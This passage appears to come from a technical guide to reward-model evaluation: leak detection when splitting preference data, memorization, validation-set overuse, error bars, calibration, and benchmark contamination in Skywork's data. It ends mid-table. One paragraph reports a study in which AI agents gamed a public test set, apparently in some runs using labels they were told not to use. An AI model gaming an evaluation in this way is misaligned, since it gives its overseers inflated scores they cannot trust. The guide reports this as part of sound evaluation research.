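Prompt and user identifiers miss some leaks. Two customers may paste the same question from a website, or two public collections may include it under different names. A leak check therefore compares the texts themselves, usually the prompts, because responses to unrelated questions share stock phrases such as refusals.

1. Normalize each prompt. Lin and colleagues convert variants of the same character to one standard form (a Unicode procedure called NFKC), change capitals to lower case, reduce each run of spaces or line breaks to one space, and trim the ends.
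2. Compute a hash of each normalized prompt, a short code that is always the same for the same text. Prompts with equal hashes are exact matches.
3. List the n-grams in each prompt, meaning every run of n consecutive words, and build an index that shows which prompts contain each one. Two prompts match if they share enough n-grams.
4. Treat every match as a link and put all linked prompts in one group. If the first prompt matches the second and the second matches the third, all three belong together. Add links between prompts that share a conversation, a user or whatever unit the split has to respect.
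5. Assign each whole group at random to training, validation or test, until the sets have roughly the intended sizes. Every pair goes where its prompt goes.
6. Compare the finished sets again and count the groups that appear in more than one. The count must be zero.

Exact matching alone can find a substantial leak. Lin and colleagues set aside 24,806 pairs for a final comparison of their reward models, then dropped 2,245 of these pairs (9%) because the normalized prompt also occurred in another set. The prompts of 121 pairs were in the training set, 904 in the validation set and 1,252 in the test set, with some in more than one. Checking only against the training set would have missed most of these overlaps, which matter because validation and test pairs may already have influenced earlier decisions.

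The next table shows what each step can do by comparing four invented prompts with this one: "Write a short poem about a lighthouse keeper who has never seen the sea." The prompt has 14 words and therefore seven 8-grams.

| Other prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| The same words in capitals, with extra spaces | Exact match after normalization |
| "Please write a short poem about a lighthouse keeper who has never seen the sea, in rhyme." | Shares all seven 8-grams |
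| The same sentence with "museum" in place of "lighthouse" | Shares no 8-gram and one 7-gram |
| "Compose a few verses on a man who tends a lighthouse but has yet to see the ocean." | Shares nothing useful |

### Choosing n and the threshold

The check is sensitive to n. Every run of eight words in the original museum prompt includes "lighthouse", so changing that one word removes every shared 8-gram. A smaller n catches more edited copies but also flags more unrelated prompts that happen to share a phrase. Developers haven't settled on a value. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveyed how developers of leading models said they removed benchmark items from training data, and found n-gram lengths from 10 to 20.

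Short prompts need a separate rule, since a six-word question has no 8-gram. *Hubble* (2025), a study of how language models memorise text, bases the required match length on the length of the item. Items of up to 40 tokens have to match in full. Longer items need a matching run half their length, so a 100-token item counts as found if the training data contains one of its 50-token runs. Some test items were so short that deleting every training document containing them would have removed too much data, so *Hubble* deleted those test items instead.

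The strictest threshold is a single shared n-gram. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) flags a document if it shares any 13-gram with a test item, and treats the counts as upper bounds on copied text. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, natolambert likewise counted any shared run of 7 to 13 words when looking for RewardBench prompts in Skywork's preference data.

A softer threshold uses the share of n-grams that two texts have in common. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared n-grams by the number that occur in either text. For the lighthouse prompt and its "Please" version, it is 7/10 = 0.7. But the similarity falls quickly when one text is much longer than the other. If a 200-word request contained the whole lighthouse prompt, the similarity would be only 7/193, or less than 0.04. Dividing the number of shared n-grams by the number in the shorter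 text gives 1 in both cases, and is safer for finding quoted prompts.

### False alarms from boilerplate

Many prompts begin with the seven words "I want you to act as a", and exam questions share instructions such as "choose the correct answer from the following options". A check that treats one shared 7-gram as a match would link all such prompts, and step 4 would then combine thousands of unrelated prompts into one group.

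Developers can reduce these false alarms by removing common wording before matching. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training data set, used search patterns to delete boilerplate and exam instructions, and also dropped common words such as "the". From the 13-grams in each benchmark's test items, it then removed any that also occur in the benchmark's own training set, since wording common to both is probably part of the format. Developers can also keep the boilerplate but give it less weight. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a check that starts from any shared 8-gram, extends the match token by token, and gives rare n-grams more weight in the score. The check also requires short items to match more closely than long ones.

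In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 12,999 training prompts with the prompts of five benchmarks. Their rule was to remove a training prompt if it matched a benchmark prompt exactly after normalization, or if the two shared both enough n-grams and a specific anchor, such as a quoted title, a named entity, a source document or a long reference text. They avoided comparing single words because long writing prompts share so many general academic expressions.

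The rule removed 27 prompts, all from a collection of writing tasks. Twelve matched WritingBench and 15 matched Creative Writing v3. The rule discards little data, but it may have missed other leaked prompts. For example, the lighthouse prompt contains no title or name, so a nearly identical copy could pass.

How strict the matching should be depends on what the developer does with the matches. Weng and colleagues deleted matching prompts, so each false match removed a training example. When a developer is splitting one data set, a false match only puts two unrelated prompts on the same side of the split, without losing any data. The developer can therefore accept looser matches, as long as shared boilerplate doesn't link the whole data set into one group.

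### Paraphrases, translations and reordered options

Word matching misses copies that have been paraphrased or translated. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges this limit in its own check, and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which covers a training set in 36 languages, warns that translated benchmark items can escape a text comparison and still raise scores.

Comparing embeddings can catch paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match and equals 1 when they are the same. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes training a model to verify claims. Its filter removes a training claim if the claim's estimated Jaccard similarity to a held-out claim reaches 0.7 or its cosine similarity reaches 0.90. Embeddings can also cause false alarms.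 "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?" look almost the same to many embedding models but have opposite answers. An embedding model trained on several languages might also find translations, though its threshold would need testing on known pairs.

Reordering is easier to handle. Two copies of a multiple-choice question with the options in different orders have different hashes, and if the question is short, they may share no long run of words. Sorting the options alphabetically before hashing makes the copies identical. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) applies this idea to the sentences of short stories about where objects are. On another set of artificial reasoning problems, it keeps only the sentences needed to answer each question. In one task there, 80.2% of the test items then matched an item in the training set, so irrelevant sentences can hide a large overlap.

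Comparing preference pairs cannot show what the starting model was trained on before the developer obtained it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes base models that were given some solved examples and a question from a benchmark. The models answered the question, then wrote out other questions from the same test set with the correct answers, although those questions were not in the input. A reward model built on such a base model could have been exposed to its test prompts even if the preference data passed every check.

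### Split first, then augment, filter and balance

The split has to come before any step that copies or changes pairs. Kirin's other probe shows why. Its input was the difference between the internal states for the chosen and rejected replies. The first version of the paper turned every pair into two rows, the difference and its negative, and then split the rows at random. Flipping the sign of the input flipped the sign of the probe's score, so if the probe had fitted one row of a pair in training, it automatically got the other row right in the test. It scored 84.5%, while a probe of this kind scored 61.5% when Kirin split by pair.

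Any other form of augmentation can leak in the same way, so paraphrased prompts, translated pairs and copies with added formatting all have to stay in the same split as the original. In *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs*, the developers first split the data into 754 training examples and 141 held-out examples, then turned each training example into two preference pairs, for a total of 1,508.

Balancing often means duplicating rare pairs. If a developer does this before a random 90/10 split, each copy in the test set has a 90% chance that its duplicate is in the training set. The test set should also keep its natural mix. If the longer response wins 62% of real comparisons, a test set balanced to 50% measures accuracy on a mix of pairs that the reward model won't be used on.

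Any step that learns from the data should also be confined to the training set, including filtering that depends on a trained model, such as the k-fold search for wrong labels. Lin and colleagues, for example, used simple text features and compressed internal states to estimate how clear each preference was, and they fitted the compression and the feature scaling on training pairs alone. The format checks apply fixed rules, so they can run on all the data before the split.

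RLHF projects often collect more labels after the first reward model is finished. New responses to an old prompt should go in the same set as that prompt, and the developer must check new prompts for leaks against all the existing sets before assigning them.

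## Why a score on the training data says little

After cleaning and splitting the pairs, a developer can train the reward model and score it on each set. The score on the training pairs is usually the highest and the least informative, because a model can get those pairs right by memorizing them.

Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong at random. A reward model that always recognises the better response agrees with 75% of the labels, whether or not it trained on them. A model that memorised every training label and learned nothing about quality scores 100% on the training pairs and 50% on new ones. The second model therefore scores 25 points higher on the training data, even though it is no better than chance on new pairs. If the first model has also memorised its training labels, both score 100% and training accuracy doesn't show which is better.

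| Reward model | Training pairs | New pairs, a quarter of labels wrong | New pairs, all labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge, no memorization | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Perfect judge that also memorised its training labels | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Pure memorizer | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Noisy labels also shrink the differences between models on new pairs. If a model picks the better response with probability a, and a share e of the labels is wrong, its expected accuracy is

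a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e = 0.25, this equals 0.25 + 0.5a. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, so the test shows only half of any real improvement. The formula assumes that annotators' mistakes are random, so it doesn't apply if they share a bias that the model can learn.

A real reward model has done about as poorly on new pairs as a pure memorizer would. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained entirely on random labels scored 53.2% on RewardBench and 45.2% on RM-Bench, where guessing gives about 50%. The same kind of model scored 84.3% on RewardBench when trained on labels with no added noise.

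### What training accuracy is good for

Training accuracy is useful for finding bugs. One quick test is to train on 50 pairs for many passes. A network with a billion parameters should memorise them and get close to 100%. If it doesn't, its weights may be frozen, the code may be reading the score from a padding token, or truncation may have made the two responses in a pair identical.

Comparing training accuracy with validation accuracy can reveal more. These are typical combinations for a finished model on ordinary preference data:

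| Training | Validation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | The model isn't learning, or the labels are random |
| 72% | 70% | The model has memorised little, and label noise or model size may be the limit |
| 99% | 70% | The model has memorised its training pairs |
| 99% | 98% | A label leak, or copies of the same pairs on both sides of the split |
| 75% | 25% | Someone swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the validation file |

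The gap between training and validation accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model. A model with 99% training accuracy and 71% validation accuracy ranks new pairs better than one with 75% and 69%, despite its larger gap. The gap mainly indicates how much of the training accuracy comes from memorization, and only if both sets contain the same mix of sources.

The accuracy logged during training can also mislead. Training software usually scores each batch before updating the model on it. In the first epoch, the pairs are new to the model, so the logged accuracy is close to a held-out score as long as prompts and responses don't repeat. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on the pairs being scored. A sudden drop in the loss at the start of an epoch is therefore a sign of memorization, but it can look like progress to someone watching only the training curve.

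How fast a model overfits depends on the data. *SCAN* (2025) describes a process reward model that its developers trained for a single epoch because more epochs led to rapid overfitting. Overfitting was faster with synthetic labels than with human ones.

### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization for each pair. They trained 25 copies of the same reward model, each on a different subset of a data set, so that each pair was in 20 of the subsets. For each pair, they averaged the probability that the models gave to the user's actual choice, once over the 20 models that had trained on the pair and once over the five that hadn't. The first average minus the second is called counterfactual memorization. For example, averages of 0.95 and 0.60 give 0.35.

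Each subset contained either all of a user's pairs or none of them. The subsets were also arranged so that no two users were left out together more than three times in five.

The study used two collections in which people chatted with language models and judged the answers:

| | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 1,400 | About 770 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Source of responses | 21 language models | One language model |
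| Judgment | Each response rated from 1 to 100 | Best of four responses |

COMMUNITY here means a balanced, English-only subset of a larger collection, with users from India and the United States. PRISM compares responses from different models only in the first turn of a conversation, and the model that wins that turn writes all the later responses.

The researchers trained each reward model for three epochs, starting from Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. The training loss dropped sharply after each epoch, but held-out accuracy was highest after the first, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% after the third. The researchers continued past the first epoch to make memorization easier to study.

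The great majority of pairs did better when they were in the training data. Most also did fairly well when they were left out, and few pairs showed a very large difference between the two cases. To find out what these few pairs had in common, the team compared the chosen and rejected responses on 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotion, and added what the collections recorded about users and models. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's results from this information and estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

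In PRISM, the probability that the models gave to the user's choice rose steadily with the gap between the user's two ratings, but only for pairs in the training data. For unseen pairs, it hardly changed except at the extremes. The models were very confident about the easy pairs they had trained on, where the user strongly preferred one response, but couldn't identify clear preferences in new pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of memory, since an ideal reward model would handle easy pairs with general rules and memorise only the difficult ones.

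The PRISM models' training loss may explain part of this result, because it included a margin term, based on the one in Llama 2, that pushes the model towards wider margins on stronger preferences. However, the same pattern appeared with COMMUNITY, where training used no such term. COMMUNITY has no ratings, so the team estimated preference strength from cases where several users had judged the same responses.

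In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models gave higher scores to responses from the language models that users usually preferred. When one of these popular models lost a comparison, the reward models did much worse than usual if the pair was unseen, but only moderately worse if they had trained on it. They seem to have learned to recognise each model's style, then memorised the exceptions. They also preferred longer and more complex answers on unseen pairs, and memorised training pairs in which the simpler answer won.

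In COMMUNITY, information about users was the second-strongest predictor. The effect came mostly from people with no more than secondary education, whose choices the reward models predicted poorly unless those choices were in the training data. The models were not given anyone's education level. The team found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. The team therefore describes the effect as memorization of how the data was collected. But the second wave included hardly anyone else, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of recruitment from that of education. These users also make up only about one seventh of the total, so their choices may be harder to predict because the models trained on fewer examples of them.

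These findings also matter for held-out scores. When a developer tests a PRISM reward model on new PRISM users, the responses still come from the same 21 language models, so recognising their styles still helps the reward model score well. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend also testing on groups of users or response models that are absent from the training data.

Their study has several limits:

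- The reward models were small, and the team trained only about 2% of the parameters, a method that generally leads to less memorization than training all of them. Three epochs, on the other hand, probably led to more memorization than the usual single epoch.
- The team repeated the PRISM experiment with a model of three billion parameters, but each pair was in only eight training runs and absent from two. The results correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, with slightly more memorization. The team doesn't extend its conclusions to models with more than 10 billion parameters.
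- Five held-out runs per pair give a noisy estimate. The features explained only 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY.
- The links between features and memorization are correlations. Showing that a reward model uses a feature would require changing the feature and measuring the effect.

Splitting COMMUNITY by user may still leave a few held-out pairs with copies in the training data, because about 2% of the time users received a ready-made first prompt that other users may have received too. Any such copies would make memorization look slightly weaker than it was.

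### How a validation set gets used up

A model can also fit held-out pairs without training on them. Each time a developer uses the validation score to choose a checkpoint, a learning rate or a mixture of data sources, some information about the validation labels influences the model.

The simplest case is the one met earlier, in which the best of several equally good models owes its lead to luck. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is

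√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 70% accuracy and 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so if 20 models are all truly 70% accurate, the best of them scores about 2.7 points above its true accuracy. The next table gives this excess, in percentage points, for other numbers of models and pairs.

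| Models compared | 250 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The best score among several models tends to overstate that model's true accuracy, especially on a small test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 50 models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, are compared on 200 cases. The best one is expected to score 91.2%. As an exercise, Lambert suggests building a held-out set of 50 to 200 examples to use while tuning a reward model. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 6.5 points with 50 pairs and 3.2 with 200. Sets of this size are large enough to reveal a broken run, but too small for choosing between models a few points apart.

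The figures in the table assume that the models make independent errors, but the errors of real candidates are usually correlated. Two checkpoints from one training run rank most pairs the same way, so luck affects their scores similarly. If the correlation between any two models' scores is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the excess of 2.7 points falls to 1.2.

Repeated tuning can do more damage than a single choice, because each new model can use information from earlier scores. In an extreme example, someone fills in random answers for 1,000 validation pairs, checks the score, and reverses all the answers if it is below 50%. After doing this 400 times, they take the majority answer for each pair. Each set of answers is right only slightly more than half the time, but the majority answers are right on about 69% of the validation pairs. A model built this way would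 still score about 50% on new pairs.

According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error from this kind of tuning grows in the worst case with √(k/n), where k is the number of models scored. If the developer fixes all the models in advance, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a limit that grows with √(log k / n). Going from 20 models to 2,000 multiplies the first by 10 but the second by only 1.6. Hardt (2017) explains in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that tuning makes the model depend on the held-out data, which invalidates the usual confidence intervals.

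Prasad and colleagues gave AI agents a task where they could overfit in this way. The labels were coin flips, so no method could do better than 50% on new data except by luck, but the agents could check their score on a public test set as often as they liked. In runs that the study's AI judges classified as cheating, accuracy was a median of 25 points higher on the public test set than on a hidden one, compared with 0.5 points in the other runs. Repeated scoring may have caused this gap, but so may the public labels, which the agents could read but were told not to use directly. The judges also saw the hidden scores, so the gap itself may have influenced their verdicts.

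Reusing a test set seems to do much less harm in ordinary research than in the worst case. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites studies of popular data sets and Kaggle classification competitions that found little overfitting to reused test sets. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* attributes this partly to competing models making similar mistakes. These findings are reassuring for large, widely used test sets. A developer who uses a few hundred private pairs to choose among dozens of reward models has less protection against overfitting, because the standard error alone is several percentage points.

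Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem if the developer keeps making decisions based on its results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes Thresholdout, which returns the training score unless it clearly differs from the held-out score. In that case, it returns the held-out score with noise added. Each query therefore reveals less about the held-out labels. Keeping a separate test set is simpler for most reward model projects.

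### Reporting a held-out score

The reported score should come from a test set that has not influenced any decision. *Model validation in machine learning* calls this a lockbox. If the result leads the developer to change the model, the next version needs a new lockbox. It also helps to report how many models the developer compared on the validation set, since the gap between validation and test scores should grow with that number.

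#### Standard errors when pairs share a prompt

Because pairs from one prompt aren't independent, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) makes a score look too precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which allows results within a group to be correlated. When every prompt has the same number of pairs, a developer can calculate it in three steps:

1. For each prompt, subtract the expected number of correct pairs from the actual number.
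2. Square these differences and add them up.
3. Take the square root of the sum and divide it by the total number of pairs.

Suppose the test set has 250 prompts, each with one chosen response paired with four rejected ones. If the model ranks 700 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, its accuracy is 70%, or an average of 2.8 correct pairs out of four per prompt.

| Correct pairs out of four | Prompts | Difference from 2.8 | Squared difference × prompts |
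|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 110 | 1.2 | 158.4 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 40 | −0.8 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 30 | −1.8 | 97.2 |
| 0 | 20 | −2.8 | 156.8 |
| Total | 250 | | 440.0 |

The clustered standard error is √440/1,000, or 2.1 points, compared with 1.4 points from the simple formula. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from 65.9% to 74.1%. The simple formula would give 67.2% to 72.8%. The 1,000 pairs contain about as much information as 477 independent ones.

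The size of the correction depends on the data. Miller compared clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered error was 1.10 times as large as the simple one on one reading test and 3.05 times as large on another, where many questions shared a passage. It was 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test that has each question in several languages.

A developer can also estimate the interval by resampling. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. If the test set contains many prompts from each user, the groups should usually be users, because one person's prompts and preferences may be alike.

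#### Comparing two reward models

When two reward models are scored on the same pairs, the developer should calculate the difference pair by pair. If the two scores have standard errors A and B and their results have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

√(A² + B² − 2ρAB)

If each model's score has a standard error of 1.4 points, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.0 points when their results are uncorrelated and 1.4 points when the correlation is 0.5. A three-point lead would be within the 95% margin of error if the results are uncorrelated, but just outside it if the correlation is 0.5. If several pairs share a prompt, the standard error of the difference also needs to be clustered by prompt.

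The more models a developer compares, the more likely some pair will differ by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores of nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant. The published table had only total scores, so Chandrahas could not run a paired test, which compares answers question by question and might have shown some of the three gaps to be significant. Still, a test with 1,000 preference pairs is far less precise, so small gaps between reward models on such a test deserve little weight.

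#### Results by domain

A reward model's accuracy can vary widely between kinds of prompts, and an average doesn't show this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained a reward model without added noise that averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, but scored 94.1% on the ordinary chat pairs and 72.8% on the difficult ones. A developer who plans to use a reward model mainly on difficult conversations would learn little from that average.

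Scores for each domain are less precise because they rest on fewer pairs. If 1,000 independent pairs are split equally among five domains, each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points at 70% accuracy. The report should therefore give the number of pairs and an interval for each domain. The developer should choose the domains before seeing the results, since someone who tries enough ways of dividing the pairs will eventually find a domain where the model looks unusually good or bad.

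#### Calibration

A reward model's probabilities σ(m) are calibrated if they match how often annotators choose each response. Among pairs for which the model gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance, annotators should have chosen that response about 80% of the time.

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The developer sorts the pairs into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual share of wins, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. If every prediction is the probability that the chosen response wins, the actual share is always 100%, so even a well-calibrated prediction of 60% would look 40 points too low. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every pair in both orders, with opposite labels.

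In the earlier example of a model that ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, further training stretched the margins from 1 and −1 to 3 and −3. The model's confidence rose from 73% to 95%, so its calibration error rose from 3 points to 25. Dividing the stretched scores by 3.5 would lower its confidence to about 70% without changing how it ranks any responses. The developer should choose the divisor on validation pairs, because choosing it on test pairs would make the calibration look better than it is.

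*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy and calibration error for three models on RewardBench. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9%, and their calibration errors were 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2%, respectively. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2 and shows results for the ten best-calibrated ones. Those ten were selected and measured on the same data, so their calibration probably looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

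Small test sets make calibration look worse than it is. With 1,000 pairs in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a measured error of about three points, because the actual share in each bin varies by chance.

#### The ceiling set by human agreement

A score of 72% may be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how often people agree. The highest score a reward model could reach can exceed the rate at which two annotators agree. If a share p of annotators prefers the more popular response in a pair, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always picks the more popular response agrees with an annotator with probability p, which is at least as large.

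InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If opinion were split in the same proportion on every pair, the ceiling on accuracy would be 83.6%. If the labelers all agreed on some pairs and were evenly divided on the rest, it would be only about 72.6%. The true ceiling lies between these values, so the InstructGPT reward models, with 72.4% accuracy on familiar labelers, could have been at the ceiling or as much as about 11 points below it. A score clearly above 83.6% would suggest a leak.

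To narrow this range, a developer can collect several labels for each test pair. The developer should use some of the votes to pick the more popular response and the others to measure how often annotators agree with it. Using the same votes for both would set the ceiling too high. If people are evenly divided on a pair, for example, the winning side of ten votes gets 62% on average rather than 50%.

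## Public benchmarks whose items reached the training data

Public benchmarks let teams compare their reward models on the same prompts and answers, which private test sets don't allow because each team tests on different pairs. A reward model scores the answers to each prompt, and its result is usually the share of prompts on which the right answer scores highest. But anyone can download a benchmark's items, so they can end up in a reward model's training data.

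### How the main benchmarks differ

The table covers five benchmarks, using descriptions by Liu and colleagues and Malik and colleagues. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts.

| Benchmark | Source of prompts | Answers per prompt | What decides the right answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 23 existing data sources | 2 | Semi-automatic construction with manual checks | 50% |
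| RM-Bench | Existing tests, including AlpacaEval, HumanEval and MATH | 2 | Small changes that introduce errors | 50% |
| PPE Preference | Users of Chatbot Arena | 2 | Users' votes | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | Existing tests, including MATH and MMLU-Pro | 32 | Known solutions | 50% on pairs |
| JudgeBench | MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench | 2 | Known solutions | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unpublished messages from chatbot users | 4, usually one right | Automatic and manual checks, depending on the subject | 25% |

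AlpacaEval contains general requests, HumanEval contains programming problems, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Developers also use these tests to evaluate language models, so many of the prompts had circulated widely before anyone built a reward model benchmark from them.

RM-Bench also tests whether style misleads a reward model. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the better style. One early reward model from Skywork AI scored 74.2% when the styles matched and 49.3% on the hard comparisons, which is no better than guessing.

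Scores on benchmarks with different chance levels aren't directly comparable. A score of 73 is 46% of the way from chance to a perfect score on RewardBench, but about 64% of the way on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2's format is also harder, because the right answer has to beat three wrong ones. A model that wins each comparison 93% of the time would win all three about 80% of the time if its errors were independent.

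RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, 102 of which have several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. A reward model does well on these prompts if every right answer scores above every wrong one and the right answers score close together.

### RewardBench prompts in Skywork's training data

Skywork AI released a preference set in September 2024, and a reward model trained on it took first place on RewardBench. The set contains 81,973 pairs, all from public sources (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). Nearly three quarters of them came from Magpie, a method for generating synthetic training data. Magpie gives a chat model only the part of its template that comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message as if it were the user and answers it. Another reward model scored five answers to each message, and the highest- and lowest-scoring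 answers became the chosen and rejected responses.

Nathan Lambert (natolambert on GitHub), who works on RewardBench, checked the set for runs of 7 to 13 words that also appear in RewardBench prompts. He found 673 matches and wrote that he would never have expected a Magpie data set to be contaminated.

| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
|---|---|
| Coding, in six programming languages | 297 |
| Mathematics | 233 |
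| Requests a model should refuse | 65 |
| LLMBar, a test of instruction following | 36 |
| AlpacaEval | 32 |
| MT-Bench | 10 |

Each programming language has 44 to 53 coding matches. RewardBench repeats the same problems in each language, so these matches may involve only about 50 distinct problems. Lambert's script also searches six of Skywork's data sources separately and counts a RewardBench prompt once for each source that contains a match. The number of different RewardBench prompts affected could therefore be lower than 673 (23% of the benchmark).

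Some of the matches are clearly copies, including a long request to play a guessing game about the user's personality and another for a TikTok advertising keyword generator. Many others may only share wording. Liu and colleagues counted 5,402 matching prompts in Skywork, at least eight for every RewardBench prompt affected, which is more than one would expect from simple copying.

Lambert's best guess about the cause was that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on some of these prompts. That model wrote the messages in Magpie Ultra, the source of most of the overlap, and may have reproduced prompts from its training data. Prompts could also have been copied from training data into the benchmark, since some LLMBar prompts in RewardBench came from Alpaca, a popular training set.

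Skywork then removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra. This took out about 4,957 pairs, or 6% of the training set, and reduced the number of matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445. The number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell much less, from 673 to 460, because most of those prompts also matched text in other sources. By this check, the set that Skywork calls decontaminated still overlaps with a good part of RewardBench. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the remaining overlap but thought it was probably benign.

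### Did the overlap raise the scores?

Skywork retrained both of its reward models on the cleaned set. If the removed prompts had inflated the results, RewardBench scores should have fallen, while scores on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly new, should have stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues later tested all four models on both benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench, before | RewardBench, after | RewardBench 2, before | RewardBench 2, after |
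|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 93.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 94.3 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

The scores moved in the opposite direction, rising by about half a point on RewardBench and falling by 0.5 and 1.3 points on RewardBench 2. Changes this small could easily be noise on either benchmark.

The comparison also has two limitations. When Skywork retrained the models, it began using a small validation set to decide when to stop training, which may have improved them. The data also still contained 460 RewardBench matches. The team ran a further test without any of the matching pairs and reported virtually identical results, so the remaining matches probably made little difference.

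Results from other models also suggest that overlapping prompts aren't enough to produce a high score. Preference 700K, another public collection, matched 800 RewardBench prompts, more than Skywork's set did. But when Liu and colleagues trained the same two starting models on it, the resulting models scored only 86.9 and 88.1.

One reason may be that only the prompts overlapped. RewardBench's chosen and rejected answers were not part of the match, so a reward model could not simply memorise which of the two should win. It could still have benefited from training on the same problem, especially in mathematics, where a good chosen response contains the right solution. Liu and colleagues suggested that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, but they left a closer check for later work.

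So the removed pairs probably inflated the RewardBench scores by a point at most, if at all. A model that scores 93 may still do worse on new prompts. Both models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, and the format, the harder questions and familiarity with the old prompts could all have contributed. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related among other teams' reward models than among their own, which they had not tuned to either benchmark. They take this as a possible sign that outside developers had optimized for RewardBench.

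On RM-Bench, the Llama model's score dropped from 71.8 to 64.7 after cleaning, while the Gemma model's fell only from 68.5 to 67.6. RM-Bench shares several sources with RewardBench, so the removed pairs might have raised the Llama model's RM-Bench score. But the drop is weak evidence of contamination, because there was only one training run per model and the Gemma model's score barely changed.

### Removing an irrelevant instruction from JudgeBench

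In July 2025, Skywork released a second series of reward models, trained on 26 million pairs. An experimental version, built on Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks that Skywork used.

Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found the Skywork model's benchmark scores too good to be true. Wang, the first author of the HelpSteer2-Preference study, develops reward models that compete with Skywork's. The benchmarks measure quite different things, and scores on PPE Preference and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.03 among earlier models. The JudgeBench score seemed especially odd because the benchmark's difficult reasoning questions should favour models that work through a problem before judging, whereas the Skywork model is a conventional reward model that writes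 no reasoning.

Skywork's JudgeBench score also depends on the averaging method, and Skywork used the one that makes its model look worse against OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Skywork took the plain average of four subject scores, which gives its model 83.4 and o3-mini 86.2. The official method counts every pair equally. With that method, Wang measured 82 for the Skywork model, and the JudgeBench leaderboard lists o3-mini at 80.9.

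Skywork hadn't released the training data, so Wang couldn't search it for JudgeBench items. Instead, he looked for a detail that a reward model shouldn't need. The prompts for JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions include an instruction to end the response by repeating the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". The response already states the letter elsewhere, so the string adds no information. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the string from the responses, then scored five Skywork models again.

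| Reward model | Original | Instruction removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second series, Llama 8B, with reversed pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| Second series, Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
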